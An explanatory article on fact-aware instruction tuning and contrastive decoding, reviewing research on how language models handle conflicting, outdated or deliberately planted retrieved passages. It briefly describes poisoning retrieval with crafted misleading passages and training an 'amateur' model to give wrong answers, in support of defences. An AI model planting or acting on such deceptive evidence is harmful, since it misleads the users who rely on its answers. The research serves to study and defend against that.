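# Fact-aware instruction tuning: training language models to tell truthful from misleading retrieved evidence

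## Why retrieved evidence can mislead a language model

Fact-aware instruction tuning trains a language model to answer correctly when its source documents disagree. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and give the model the results, some of which are wrong, out of date or planted to cause a wrong answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues named the method in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024). They trained an "expert" model to give truthful answers and an "amateur" model to give misleading ones, and chose each token of the answer by the difference between the two. The method is one of a family that train a model to judge the evidence in its input.

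### How passages reach the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question using documents that a search step has added to the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, introduced the term. They split the December 2018 Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The search returned the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector, usually five or ten. BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, then received the question joined to each passage, and the system combined the resulting predictions, giving more weight to passages with higher search scores.

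Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and BART together. Later work showed that RAG can do without this training. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, simply put the retrieved passage in front of the text and left the model as it was. With that help a GPT-2 model of 345 million parameters predicted Wikipedia text better than a plain GPT-2 of 762 million. Applied to a question $q$ and a retrieved passage $d$, their formula gives the probability of an answer $r$ as

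$$p_\theta(r \mid d, q) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(r_j \mid [d;q],\, r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}\big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the $j$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens, $[d;q]$ is the passage and the question joined into one text, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Each token depends on the passage, the question and the tokens already written.

Retrieval does not test whether a passage is true. The search score measures how closely a passage matches a question, and a false passage on the right subject can match as well as an accurate one. Systems that weight their passages have the same problem. *REPLUG* (2023), for instance, runs the model once for each passage and takes a weighted average of the predictions, but the weights come from the same kind of similarity score.

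A language model can also answer from knowledge stored in its weights, which papers call parametric knowledge or internal memory. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the words "The Sun" in a task about Hemingway, with no passage to copy from, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, their full system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. But stored knowledge is limited to what was in the training text. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still gives this as the reason for RAG, which helps with factual questions beyond the training data but requires more storage and computing.

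An experiment in the 2020 paper shows how much the system's answers then depend on the documents. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. Using Wikipedia from 2016, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and using Wikipedia from 2018, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When it used the 2016 Wikipedia to name the 2018 leaders, accuracy fell to 4%. The experiment supported the case for RAG, because replacing the documents had updated the system without any new training. But it also showed an ordinary way for RAG to fail. Nobody had tampered with the passages, yet the system got nearly all the 2018 leaders wrong because its copy of Wikipedia was two years old.

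### What instruction tuning changes

A model fresh from its first training merely continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of an instruction and the response that its makers want. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, set out the usual training objective. For a single example it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(r_j \mid x,\, r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}\big)$$

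Here $x$ is the whole input, which in RAG means the instruction, the passages and the question. The desired response has $n$ tokens, and $r_j$ is the $j$-th. The term $p_\theta(r_j \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $r_j$, given the input and the earlier response tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes $L$ a penalty that is zero when every desired token has probability 1 and grows as those probabilities fall. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that lower $L$. Over a whole training set, the loss is usually the sum of all examples' penalties divided by the total number of response tokens.

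Suppose the desired response is "Pierre Agostini", each name is one token, and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.9. The penalty is then −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9, or about 1.71. If training raises the first probability to 0.8, the penalty falls to about 0.33.

The formula does not account for whether a response is true. If the training set had given "Alain Aspect" as the response, the same steps would have made that name more probable, and Jin and colleagues' amateur model depends on this effect. A model can therefore learn to resist a false passage only if the training examples include false passages paired with correct responses.

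The sum also covers only the response, so the model gets no direct training in predicting the passages. Chatterjee and colleagues doubt that this is the best arrangement in general. They fine-tuned five models on three instruction sets with various weights on prompt and response tokens, and the usual loss did not give the best average score over five benchmarks for any of the 15 combinations of model and instruction set. Their instruction sets were general collections, so the result may not carry over to a set full of deliberate falsehoods, where any weight on the prompt would also train the model to produce the falsehoods.

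### Conflicts, and a question about the Nobel Prize

A knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved passage disagrees with a model's stored knowledge or with another passage. The survey *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) calls the first kind internal and the second external. Xu and colleagues' 2024 survey, as summarised in *MillStone* (2025), adds a third kind that doesn't involve retrieved passages, in which stored knowledge is inconsistent and the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common reason why a passage contradicts stored knowledge. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noise, outdated documents and crafted misinformation as causes of conflict between passages.

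Jin and colleagues illustrate both kinds of conflict with one question, "Who won the latest Nobel Prize in Physics?" The model's stored answer is Benjamin List. The search returns three passages, and the figure labels each by whether it supports the correct answer (truthful), a wrong answer (misleading) or no answer (irrelevant).

| Text | Answer it supports | Label | Correct in late 2023? | Correct in October 2026? |
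|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Benjamin List | (none) | No | No |
| Passage on the 2023 prize | Pierre Agostini, with Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier | Truthful | Yes | No |
| Passage on the 2022 prize | Alain Aspect, with John F. Clauser and Anton Zeilinger | Misleading | No | No |
| Passage on the academy that awards the prize | None | Irrelevant | – | – |

The stored answer is out of date, because it is from 2021, and it is also in the wrong field. List shared the 2021 prize in Chemistry with David MacMillan, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2021*.

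The misleading passage contains no error. Aspect, Clauser and Zeilinger did win in 2022, and the same passage would be truthful for the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2022?" It misleads only someone who asks for the latest winner after the 2023 announcement. The labels therefore depend on the question and the date as well as the passage, and a training set that attaches them to passages alone omits that information.

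The truthful passage is now outdated too. John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis won in 2025, as the Hindustan Times recalled in *Francis Halzen wins 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026), and on 6 October 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), gave the prize to Francis Halzen. A model that had learned to prefer the most recent year would still pick Agostini from these passages. It would have judged the evidence soundly but still answered incorrectly, because none of the three passages names Halzen.

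Outdated text and false text call for different checks. A date can show that a passage is outdated, but it does little to expose an invented one. Some later work distinguishes the two. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts search results into five classes: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research, conflict due to outdated information, and conflict due to misinformation. Where experts disagree, there may be no single answer for a model to find. Jin and colleagues use "misleading" for both outdated and invented text. Their figure shows an outdated passage, while for their experiments they had ChatGPT write wrong answers and supporting evidence.

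### Following the passage and getting it right

Context faithfulness means answering according to the supplied passage, whether or not the passage is true. Factual correctness means giving the true answer. The two are easy to confuse because they lead to the same answer when the passage is accurate.

An answer can be faithful to the text a model is given and still be wrong. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) puts the sentence "George Eliot died in the city of Atlanta" into the model's input, although the novelist died in London. If someone then asks where Eliot died, the faithful answer is Atlanta and the correct one is London. Which answer counts as a success depends on whether the user is checking what a document contains or writing a biography.

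Tests in this field measure different things. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) inserted a counterfactual answer, "Milan", into the context and took the output "Milan" as proof that the model was relying on the context. This is a good way to find out where an answer came from, but a model that accepts every falsehood would get a perfect score for reliance. Jin and colleagues measure correctness and faithfulness separately. Correctness is the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer, and faithfulness is the share of the model's answer tokens that appear in the evidence.

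The distinction matters for training because some proposed remedies would make a model more likely to answer Atlanta. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* identifies a problem in which models may keep to memorised facts and ignore the context, and describes prompts that make them follow the context more closely. Such prompts are the right remedy when the passage corrects outdated stored knowledge, as with the world leaders. By contrast, *Task Matters* (2025) finds that blindly following the context could be particularly harmful when one model evaluates another's output. Training to judge evidence therefore has to teach a model when to follow the context and when to disregard it.

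### What a model could go by

Four signals could help the model make that choice: its stored knowledge, agreement among the passages, cues from their source and style, and an external label.

A model can detect the error in the Atlanta sentence if it has Eliot's place of death stored in its weights. It lacks this check when a fact is too obscure or too recent to have been learned in training. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) examined obscure facts by plotting how well models had memorised facts against the popularity of the facts' subjects, and found that retrieval significantly improved smaller models. Stored knowledge can also be wrong, as List's name was, and it then counts as evidence against the passage that would correct it.

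Agreement among passages helps when several independent writers report the same thing. A model can't use it when only one passage bears on the question, or when the passages split evenly, as they do between Aspect and Agostini. It is also hard to tell from the input alone whether passages are independent, because five copies of one rumour look much like five separate reports.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of source by removing other signals. They used fictional people, buildings and events so that stored knowledge could not help, made the two conflicting values equally plausible, and presented both in plain tables to remove differences in style. They then added invented source names and measured how much each model's answer probabilities changed. Of 13 open-weight models, 11 favoured both government and newspaper sources over private persons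 and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, so repetition without independent agreement can outweigh a source's credibility. Source information is missing when the search step passes on only the text, and it cannot distinguish between passages that all come from one place, as in Lewis and colleagues' index of Wikipedia.

An outside label, or reliability label, is a mark or score that shows how far to trust a passage. It could come from a fact-checker, an editor or another program, and it is missing when nobody has rated the material. The closest equivalent in Schuster and colleagues' experiments is reputed credibility, a judgement based on third-party reports. They represented it with newspaper circulation and follower counts, and all 13 models tended to favour the more popular source. Popularity is a poor stand-in for accuracy. Even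 an honest rating of publishers would not settle the Nobel question, because the Academy's 2022 and 2023 announcements would get the same high mark and only the years in the text would separate Aspect from Agostini.

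## How models weigh conflicting evidence without special training

Before proposing a remedy, Jin and colleagues measured how eight models with no training in judging evidence answered when their retrieved passages disagreed. Seven were open-weight models from 2022 and 2023: three FLAN models with 3, 11 and 20 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2 and LLaMA2. The eighth was ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo).

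The questions came from four datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test general knowledge, PopQA records how popular each question's subject is, and MuSiQue contains questions that need two to four facts from separate passages. The researchers drew 500 or 1,000 questions from each dataset, choosing only those with supporting evidence in Wikipedia.

### Stored answers against retrieved passages

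To find a model's stored answer, the researchers asked the question without any passages and took the most probable token at each step. They then gave the model three passages that contradicted that answer. The passages were false ones written by ChatGPT if the stored answer was right, and true ones if it was wrong.

They scored each output's token overlap with the stored answer and with the passages' answer, a measure called recall. A second measure, the memorization ratio, shows how often a model kept its stored answer:

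$$MR = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_s}$$

Here $f_m$ is how often the output followed stored knowledge and $f_s$ is how often it followed the passages. The ratio excludes outputs that followed neither. A model with perfect judgement would score 100% where its stored answer was right and 0% where it was wrong.

| Model | Natural Questions, stored answer right | Natural Questions, stored answer wrong | TriviaQA, stored answer right | TriviaQA, stored answer wrong |
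|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL 3B | 7.20% | 1.32% | 16.10% | 8.84% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 13.10% | 12.92% | 19.10% | 17.39% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 8.47% | 17.53% | 16.16% | 18.39% |
| ChatGPT | 18.14% | 50.69% | 19.57% | 39.41% |

After being shown three false passages, all eight models abandoned most of the correct answers they had just given. The highest share kept on either dataset was 21.27%, for Baichuan2 13B on TriviaQA.

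ChatGPT also kept its wrong answers far more often than its right ones. Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overrate themselves. They write that ChatGPT often kept a wrong answer more than half the time, which is true on Natural Questions, by a small margin, but not on TriviaQA. It is also hard to conclude that stronger models in general behave this way, because on Natural Questions only ChatGPT and LLaMA2 13B kept wrong answers more often than right ones, and on TriviaQA the gap for LLaMA2 13B was about two points.

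The recall figures are another reason for caution. When ChatGPT's stored answer to a Natural Questions item was wrong, its output contained on average 62.58% of the correct answer's tokens and 39.23% of the stored answer's. ChatGPT tended to write long responses, and an output that mentions both answers is hard to classify as favoring one or the other.

Popularity also mattered on PopQA, where the models mostly followed the passages when the subject was obscure and relied more on stored knowledge as the subject became better known. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) sorted questions by how certain each model was of its own answer and then supplied a single contradicting source. Four of the five models followed the source in 94% to 100% of cases, with little difference between the facts they were least and most certain of. Certainty and popularity are different measures,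 so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the newer one gives less reason to hope that models will stick to well-known facts when a source contradicts them.

### Truthful passages against misleading ones

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues tested conflict among the passages. They first gave each model ten passages, some truthful and the rest irrelevant, and then introduced one misleading passage for each truthful one. On Natural Questions, recall of the correct answer fell from 61.94% to 42.59% for LLaMA2 7B and from 72.00% to 61.05% for ChatGPT. FLAN-UL2, the 20-billion-parameter model, had the largest fall, from 71.04% to 41.76%.

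LLaMA2 7B did worse with these conflicting passages than with none. Its recall on the same questions was 42.59% with them and 44.88% without. On TriviaQA the gap was wider, at 60.87% with passages and 70.14% without. A RAG system built on this model would have done better to skip retrieval whenever half the relevant passages were false, if it could have detected this.

Five of the eight models also drew more of their wording from misleading passages than from truthful ones. For LLaMA2 7B, 66.43% of its answers' tokens appeared in the misleading passages and 61.40% in the truthful ones. These shares add up to more than 100% because many words appear in both. ChatGPT was one of the three exceptions, with 67.75% for misleading passages and 70.82% for truthful ones. But ChatGPT had written the misleading passages, so it is harder to compare fairly with the other models.

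Contradictory evidence hurt performance even more on questions that needed several facts. Recall on MuSiQue kept falling as the researchers contradicted more of the steps in a question, and ChatGPT did not do well on these questions either.

Irrelevant passages can make a model's answers worse even when they contradict nothing. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that six models, when given added context, disregarded what they had learned in training in over 60% of cases, whether or not the context was relevant. For instance, a model that correctly names the director of *The Dark Knight* might fail to do so after reading a passage about medieval poetry.

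### When a majority is worth following

Jin and colleagues varied the numbers of truthful and misleading passages given to LLaMA2 7B, from two truthful and none misleading, through two of each, to none truthful and two misleading. The model's answers tended to agree with whichever side had more passages, a pattern the researchers call the majority rule. They tested only this model, so the rule may not describe the other seven.

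Following the majority can be good policy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before any reading. Each passage independently supports the correct answer with probability 0.7. If three passages support A and one supports B, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{passages})}{P(B \mid \text{passages})} = \frac{0.7^3 \times 0.3}{0.3^3 \times 0.7} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 5.4$$

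or about 5.4 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of roughly 84%. Only the size of the lead counts. For a reliability $p$, with $a$ passages on one side and $b$ on the other, the odds are $(p/(1-p))^{a-b}$, so two passages against one give odds of about 2.3 to 1.

Now suppose the three passages supporting A all copy one source. They then count as one report against one, so the odds are even. If only two of the three share a source, A has two independent reports against one, and the odds are again about 2.3 to 1. A model that counts passages would treat all of these cases alike.

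The formula also doesn't favour the majority when passages are more often wrong than right. At a reliability of 0.3, the same three-to-one lead gives odds of about 5.4 to 1 against A. Someone who can plant passages can create this situation, and may also refine each passage over several rounds to make it more deceptive.

The rule works only to the extent that the passages are independent and reliable. LLaMA2 7B's behaviour in the experiment was defensible in itself, but the misleading passages all came from ChatGPT, and two passages that one program wrote to support the same wrong answer are hardly independent. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse a preference for credible sources, which suggests that newer models have a similar weakness.

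### When a passage agrees with the stored answer

The models also preferred evidence that matched the answer they would have given without it, a tendency that Jin and colleagues call confirmation bias. The researchers had each model write a passage supporting its stored answer and placed that passage among the others. The passage was truthful evidence if the stored answer was right and misleading evidence if it was wrong. In both cases, the models more often chose the side that agreed with their stored answer.

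Some preference of this kind is reasonable. If a stored answer is right with probability 0.7 and is independent of the passages, it should count as much as one more equally reliable passage. It would turn an even split among the passages into odds of 2.3 to 1 in its favor.

In this experiment, though, the supporting passage came from the stored answer and added no information, so a model that gave weight to both counted the same evidence twice. Something similar could happen in ordinary use if a search returns a web page that was in the model's training text. The page would seem to confirm the stored answer, although the answer came from that page.

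Wording may explain part of the effect, because each model read a passage written in its own style. The experiment doesn't separate a preference for familiar answers from a preference for familiar prose.

### Does instruction tuning make models more credulous?

Fact-aware instruction tuning is a special case of instruction tuning. Two groups appear to reach opposite conclusions about how ordinary instruction tuning affects a model's handling of false text.

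Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their base versions, meaning the same models before instruction tuning. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a persuasive paragraph supporting a wrong option. One paragraph, for example, argued that Virginia was the first US state because English colonists founded Jamestown in 1607. (The correct option was Delaware.)

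The researchers first found the questions that a model answered correctly with no document. They then added the paragraph supporting a wrong option and measured how often the model switched to that option. The paragraph appeared in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message attributed to the model. On the Natural Questions items, the switching rates before and after instruction tuning were as follows.

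| Model | Same user message | Separate user message | Assistant message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9% → 67.1% | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 88.2% | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 42.8% → 54.6% | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |

When the paragraph was in a separate user message, the tuned version of every model was more susceptible than the base version on all three question sets. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning makes a model rely more on the user. But their prompt could also explain the result, because it told every model to choose the correct answer "based on the document", and a model that has become better at following instructions will do so more often. Han and colleagues also had to invent role markers for the base models, which have no chat format.

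They then told the models to answer from their own knowledge if the document appeared to contain errors. On Natural Questions, this lowered the average rate for GPT-4o by 69.1% and for GPT-4o mini by 20.1%, both relative reductions, but the rates for the four open-weight models hardly changed. At least for GPT-4o, then, much of the apparent credulity came from following the earlier prompt.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked models during instruction tuning. When the context contradicted a model's stored knowledge, reliance on the context rose at first, as they had expected, and then fell as tuning continued. The decline began early, while scores on standard benchmarks were still improving. They saw this with three general instruction-tuning datasets (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) and with Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. They attribute the decline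 to training examples in which the context agrees with the model's stored knowledge. The model can produce the desired response to these examples from its weights, so training can reinforce ignoring the context.

These findings are compatible because the two groups compared different points in training. Suppose a hypothetical model follows a contradicting document in 50% of cases before tuning, 80% early in tuning and 65% at the end. Han's group would then record a rise from 50% to 65%, and Goyal's group a fall from 80% to 65%. The tuning also differed, since Han's group used finished models whose developers had not disclosed their training data, while Goyal's group used known instruction sets.

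The form of the falsehood also matters. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and tuned versions in three model families. The tuned models followed false context much less than the base models did when it was a terse substitution of one fact for another, but both versions followed it in 88% to 100% of cases when it was a coherent passage with supporting detail. This helps explain why a test with bare substitutions might show tuned models relying less on context, but it doesn't explain all of Han's results. The false paragraphs in Han's tests were coherent, and the base models still resisted them much more often than the tuned models did.

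Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, tested models without conflicting evidence. They hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked for its content. Most of the eight open-weight models did worse after instruction tuning, but much of the loss disappeared without the chat template, the markers that label user and assistant messages. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.07% of the keywords with the template and 95.78% without it. The models also gave less attention (the internal weight on earlier tokens) to the user's text when the template was present.

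This seems at odds with Han's explanation that tuning makes models focus more on the user. But failing to find a sentence in a long text and accepting a false paragraph in a short one are different faults, and one model can have both. The cause is still disputed. If Goyal and colleagues are right, instruction tuning has no fixed tendency to make a model credulous or dismissive, and the direction depends largely on the training examples.

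### Tests of newer models

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, also tested whether models keep right answers and give up wrong ones. They had seven models judge claims from fact-checking collections repeatedly without evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if every run gave the same verdict. They then supplied false evidence where the verdict had been right and sound evidence where it had been wrong. The middle columns below cover confident verdicts only.

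| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given sound evidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.70% | 40.75% | +0.235 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56.33% | 43.65% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 49.43% | 42.76% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.59% | 29.75% | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.59% | 26.36% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.23% | 24.73% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 29.95% | 30.80% | −0.661 |

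The margin is the correction rate minus the rate at which false evidence overturned right verdicts. A positive margin means sound evidence corrected the model at a higher rate than false evidence misled it. The table adds the values for confident and uncertain verdicts.

GPT-4o-mini shows the same pattern that Jin's group saw in ChatGPT. It kept 40% of its confident right verdicts but stayed wrong on 75% of its confident errors. Only DeepSeek-v3 clearly held on to right verdicts more often than wrong ones. High accuracy without evidence did not predict this. Qwen3-32B had the best such accuracy of the seven models, judging 87.72% of the claims correctly, but its margin was negative. Within the Llama3 family, the margin improved with size, reaching 0.50 at 70 billion parameters.

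A low correction rate may result from a model misreading sound evidence rather than favoring its earlier verdict, since some of the claims concern numbers. The same study also used 3,995 claims about events after the models' training, and there Llama3-8B corrected 94.81% of its confident errors. But all of those claims were true, so a model could score well by agreeing with whatever the evidence supported.

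In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested more recent commercial models. They had a language model alter the context of each of 2,250 questions by swapping a name, shifting a date, inserting a contradiction or adding distracting evidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 84.9% of questions correctly with the original contexts and 63.0% with the altered ones. With the altered contexts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 76.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 79.4%.

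These figures are not a reliable way to rank the models, because Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the alterations and may have found them harder to detect as a result. The altered contexts also often contained other clues to the correct answer, which is probably why Gemini did better with them than with no context (44.7%).

In a harsher test, the model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular false beliefs, with a common misconception as its only context. Its accuracy was 15.0%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a worst case but did not measure accuracy on the same questions without the context, so the size of the drop is unknown.

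Instructions can help a model resist false context, but they can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered context. Telling Gemini to override the context when it conflicts with established facts raised accuracy on the altered contexts from 63.0% to 73.5%. In a five-step procedure, the model stated the context's answer and its own, then examined the premise on which they differed. This raised accuracy on the altered contexts to 78.1% but cut accuracy on the original contexts from 84.9% to 67.2%, so average accuracy over both kinds of context did not improve.

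The starkest case of models accepting evidence they could have recognised as absurd comes from medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 clinical questions and the randomised trials that answer them. They replaced the real treatment in both the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. This gave 809 altered items. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-3.1-405B, could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

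When given only the question, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the strange treatments than for the real one. When the input also included the altered trials, the models mostly answered as they had for the real treatment. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, "uncertain" answers rose by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and a model tuned for medicine did no better than the general models.

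Half of these items are weak evidence of a fault, because a made-up word could be the name of a new drug and a trial may reasonably show that a known drug has an unexpected use. The models' answers about everyday objects and poisons are much harder to excuse, and for the poisons up to 80% of their written reasoning showed no sign of hesitation. But the question asks what the studies found, so a model that reports a benefit from mustard gas may be summarising the supplied text accurately, and its failure is that it adds no warning.

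The experiment also tests stored knowledge as a defence on its own. The passages all agreed and read like real trials, and nothing else in the input contradicted the treatment, so a model could object only by drawing on what it already knew. Mo and colleagues tried to strengthen this defence in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had another model flag implausible evidence and, separately, showed each model the answer it had given without the trials. Both measures made the models' reasoning somewhat more alert, but the models still tended to accept the evidence even when the prompt pointed out its flaws. The researchers conclude that changing the input is not enough and that a solution probably requires training.

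## The original method: contrasting a truthful model with a misled one

Jin and colleagues call their method Conflict-Disentangle Contrastive Decoding, or CD². When passages conflict with each other, it subtracts an amateur model's token scores from an expert model's. Fact-aware instruction tuning trains both models. When passages conflict with a model's stored knowledge, the method subtracts the scores the model gives without the passages from those it gives with them, which requires no training.

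### How ChatGPT wrote the false passages

The training needs questions whose passages disagree. Jin and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question, its reference answer and the evidence for that answer, and had it write a wrong answer and a passage supporting it. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable tokens, to 1.0 to get inventive output. For the question of where George Eliot died, such a request might produce the answer "Brighton" and a paragraph about her last weeks by the sea. (This example is invented.)

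Earlier researchers had often made counterfactual passages by replacing one name in a real passage with another. Jin and colleagues wanted more coherent text. They cite Xie and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that models are less likely to rely on passages with swapped names, possibly because the swap makes the text incoherent. A biography that moves Eliot's death to Atlanta but keeps the London street where she lived contradicts itself, and a model trained on many such passages could learn to detect the mismatch without evaluating whether the claim is true.

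Having ChatGPT write the whole passage removes that clue but may add another. The truthful passages came from Wikipedia and the misleading ones from ChatGPT, so a model could learn to tell them apart by their writing style. The researchers describe no test that would rule this out, and no check that each invented answer was wrong.

### Training the expert and the amateur

The training set has 3,000 examples from Natural Questions. Each example contains an instruction, a question and a list of passages that disagree. The passages are numbered "Evidence 1", "Evidence 2" and so on, but the input does not label them as truthful, misleading or irrelevant. The model gets this information only indirectly, through the response that training makes more probable, so it has to find features in the text that predict which passage agrees with that response.

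In their instructions, Jin and colleagues describe the expert model as "an expert in question answering" and ask it for a correct answer based on the passages. They describe the amateur model as an amateur and ask it for an incorrect answer. In the Nobel example, both models see the same question and passages, but training would raise the probability of "Pierre Agostini" in the expert and of "Alain Aspect" in the amateur. The amateur is presumably trained on the wrong answer that ChatGPT wrote for the question, although Jin and colleagues say only that it learns to give misleading answers deliberately. They don't give the proportion of misleading passages in the training examples. For the tests, they kept the mix of ten passages from their experiment on untrained models.

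Both models started as LLaMA2 7B. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts small added matrices, here of rank 8. They went through the examples five times in batches of four, a small training run of 3,750 updates.

The idea of an amateur comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), where the amateur was simply a small model. The method subtracted the log-probabilities of a 125-million-parameter amateur from those of a 13-billion-parameter expert. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so the subtraction reduced those faults. DExperts (2021) is a closer forerunner. As Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Trusting Your Evidence*, DExperts lowers the scores of tokens favoured by an "anti-expert" that has been exposed to toxic language.

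Later evidence suggests that an amateur trained to make the relevant mistake is more useful than one that is merely small. In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared several pairs of Llama 2 models on TruthfulQA, without retrieved passages, and averaged three multiple-choice scores. The 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 40.1 alone and the 70-billion-parameter one 42.2. Contrasting the larger with the smaller also gave 42.2, no improvement on the larger model alone. Contrasting the 7-billion-parameter model with a copy fine-tuned on false answers gave 50.5, and Guo and colleagues' own way of training the false copy raised this to 53.2. They argue that an amateur trained on a few kinds of error reproduces only those kinds. This would be a concern for CD² too, since all its false passages came from one program.

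CD² is also unusual in that the amateur must be able to identify misleading passages about as well as the expert, because it has to give the misleading answer reliably. If the amateur instead gives the true answer a high score, subtracting that score makes the true answer less likely to be chosen.

### Choosing each token

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Jin and colleagues choose the next token $y_t$ by

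$$y_t = \arg\max\big(s_e(y_t \mid d, x, y_{<t}) - \beta\, s_a(y_t \mid d, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_a$ are the expert's and the amateur's logits, $d$ is the set of passages, $x$ is now the question alone, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens already chosen. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the amateur's logits count, and $\arg\max$ picks the token with the highest result. The system adds that token to the answer, gives the longer text to both models and repeats the calculation.

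The table works through one step with invented logits, treating each surname as a single token.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Difference, β = 1 | Difference, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agostini | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Aspect | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| List | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The expert scores Agostini only slightly above Aspect. If these were the only three tokens, it would give Agostini a probability of 49% and Aspect 40%. The amateur scores Aspect much higher than Agostini, so fully subtracting its scores from the expert's widens Agostini's lead from 0.2 to 1.9 and raises Agostini's probability to 74%.

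When β is 1, List overtakes Aspect even though no passage supports List. The expert's score for List is unchanged, but the amateur's score for Aspect is so high that Aspect loses more. At 0.5, the value of β used in the experiments, Aspect stays second, and List overtakes it only when β exceeds about 0.81. The order of the tokens below the top one has no effect when the system always picks the top token, but it would matter if the system sampled from the probabilities.

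In this example the expert alone would have chosen Agostini. The subtraction changes an answer only when it leaves another option with a higher score than the expert's first choice, as in Jin and colleagues' illustration of their method. There the expert's logits are 2.6 for "Benjamin", 2.3 for "Pierre" and 1.4 for "Alain", so the expert alone would begin its answer with "Benjamin". The amateur's logits are 2.1, 0.7 and 2.4. Subtracting half of these from the expert's logits leaves 1.55, 1.95 and 0.2, so the answer begins with "Pierre".

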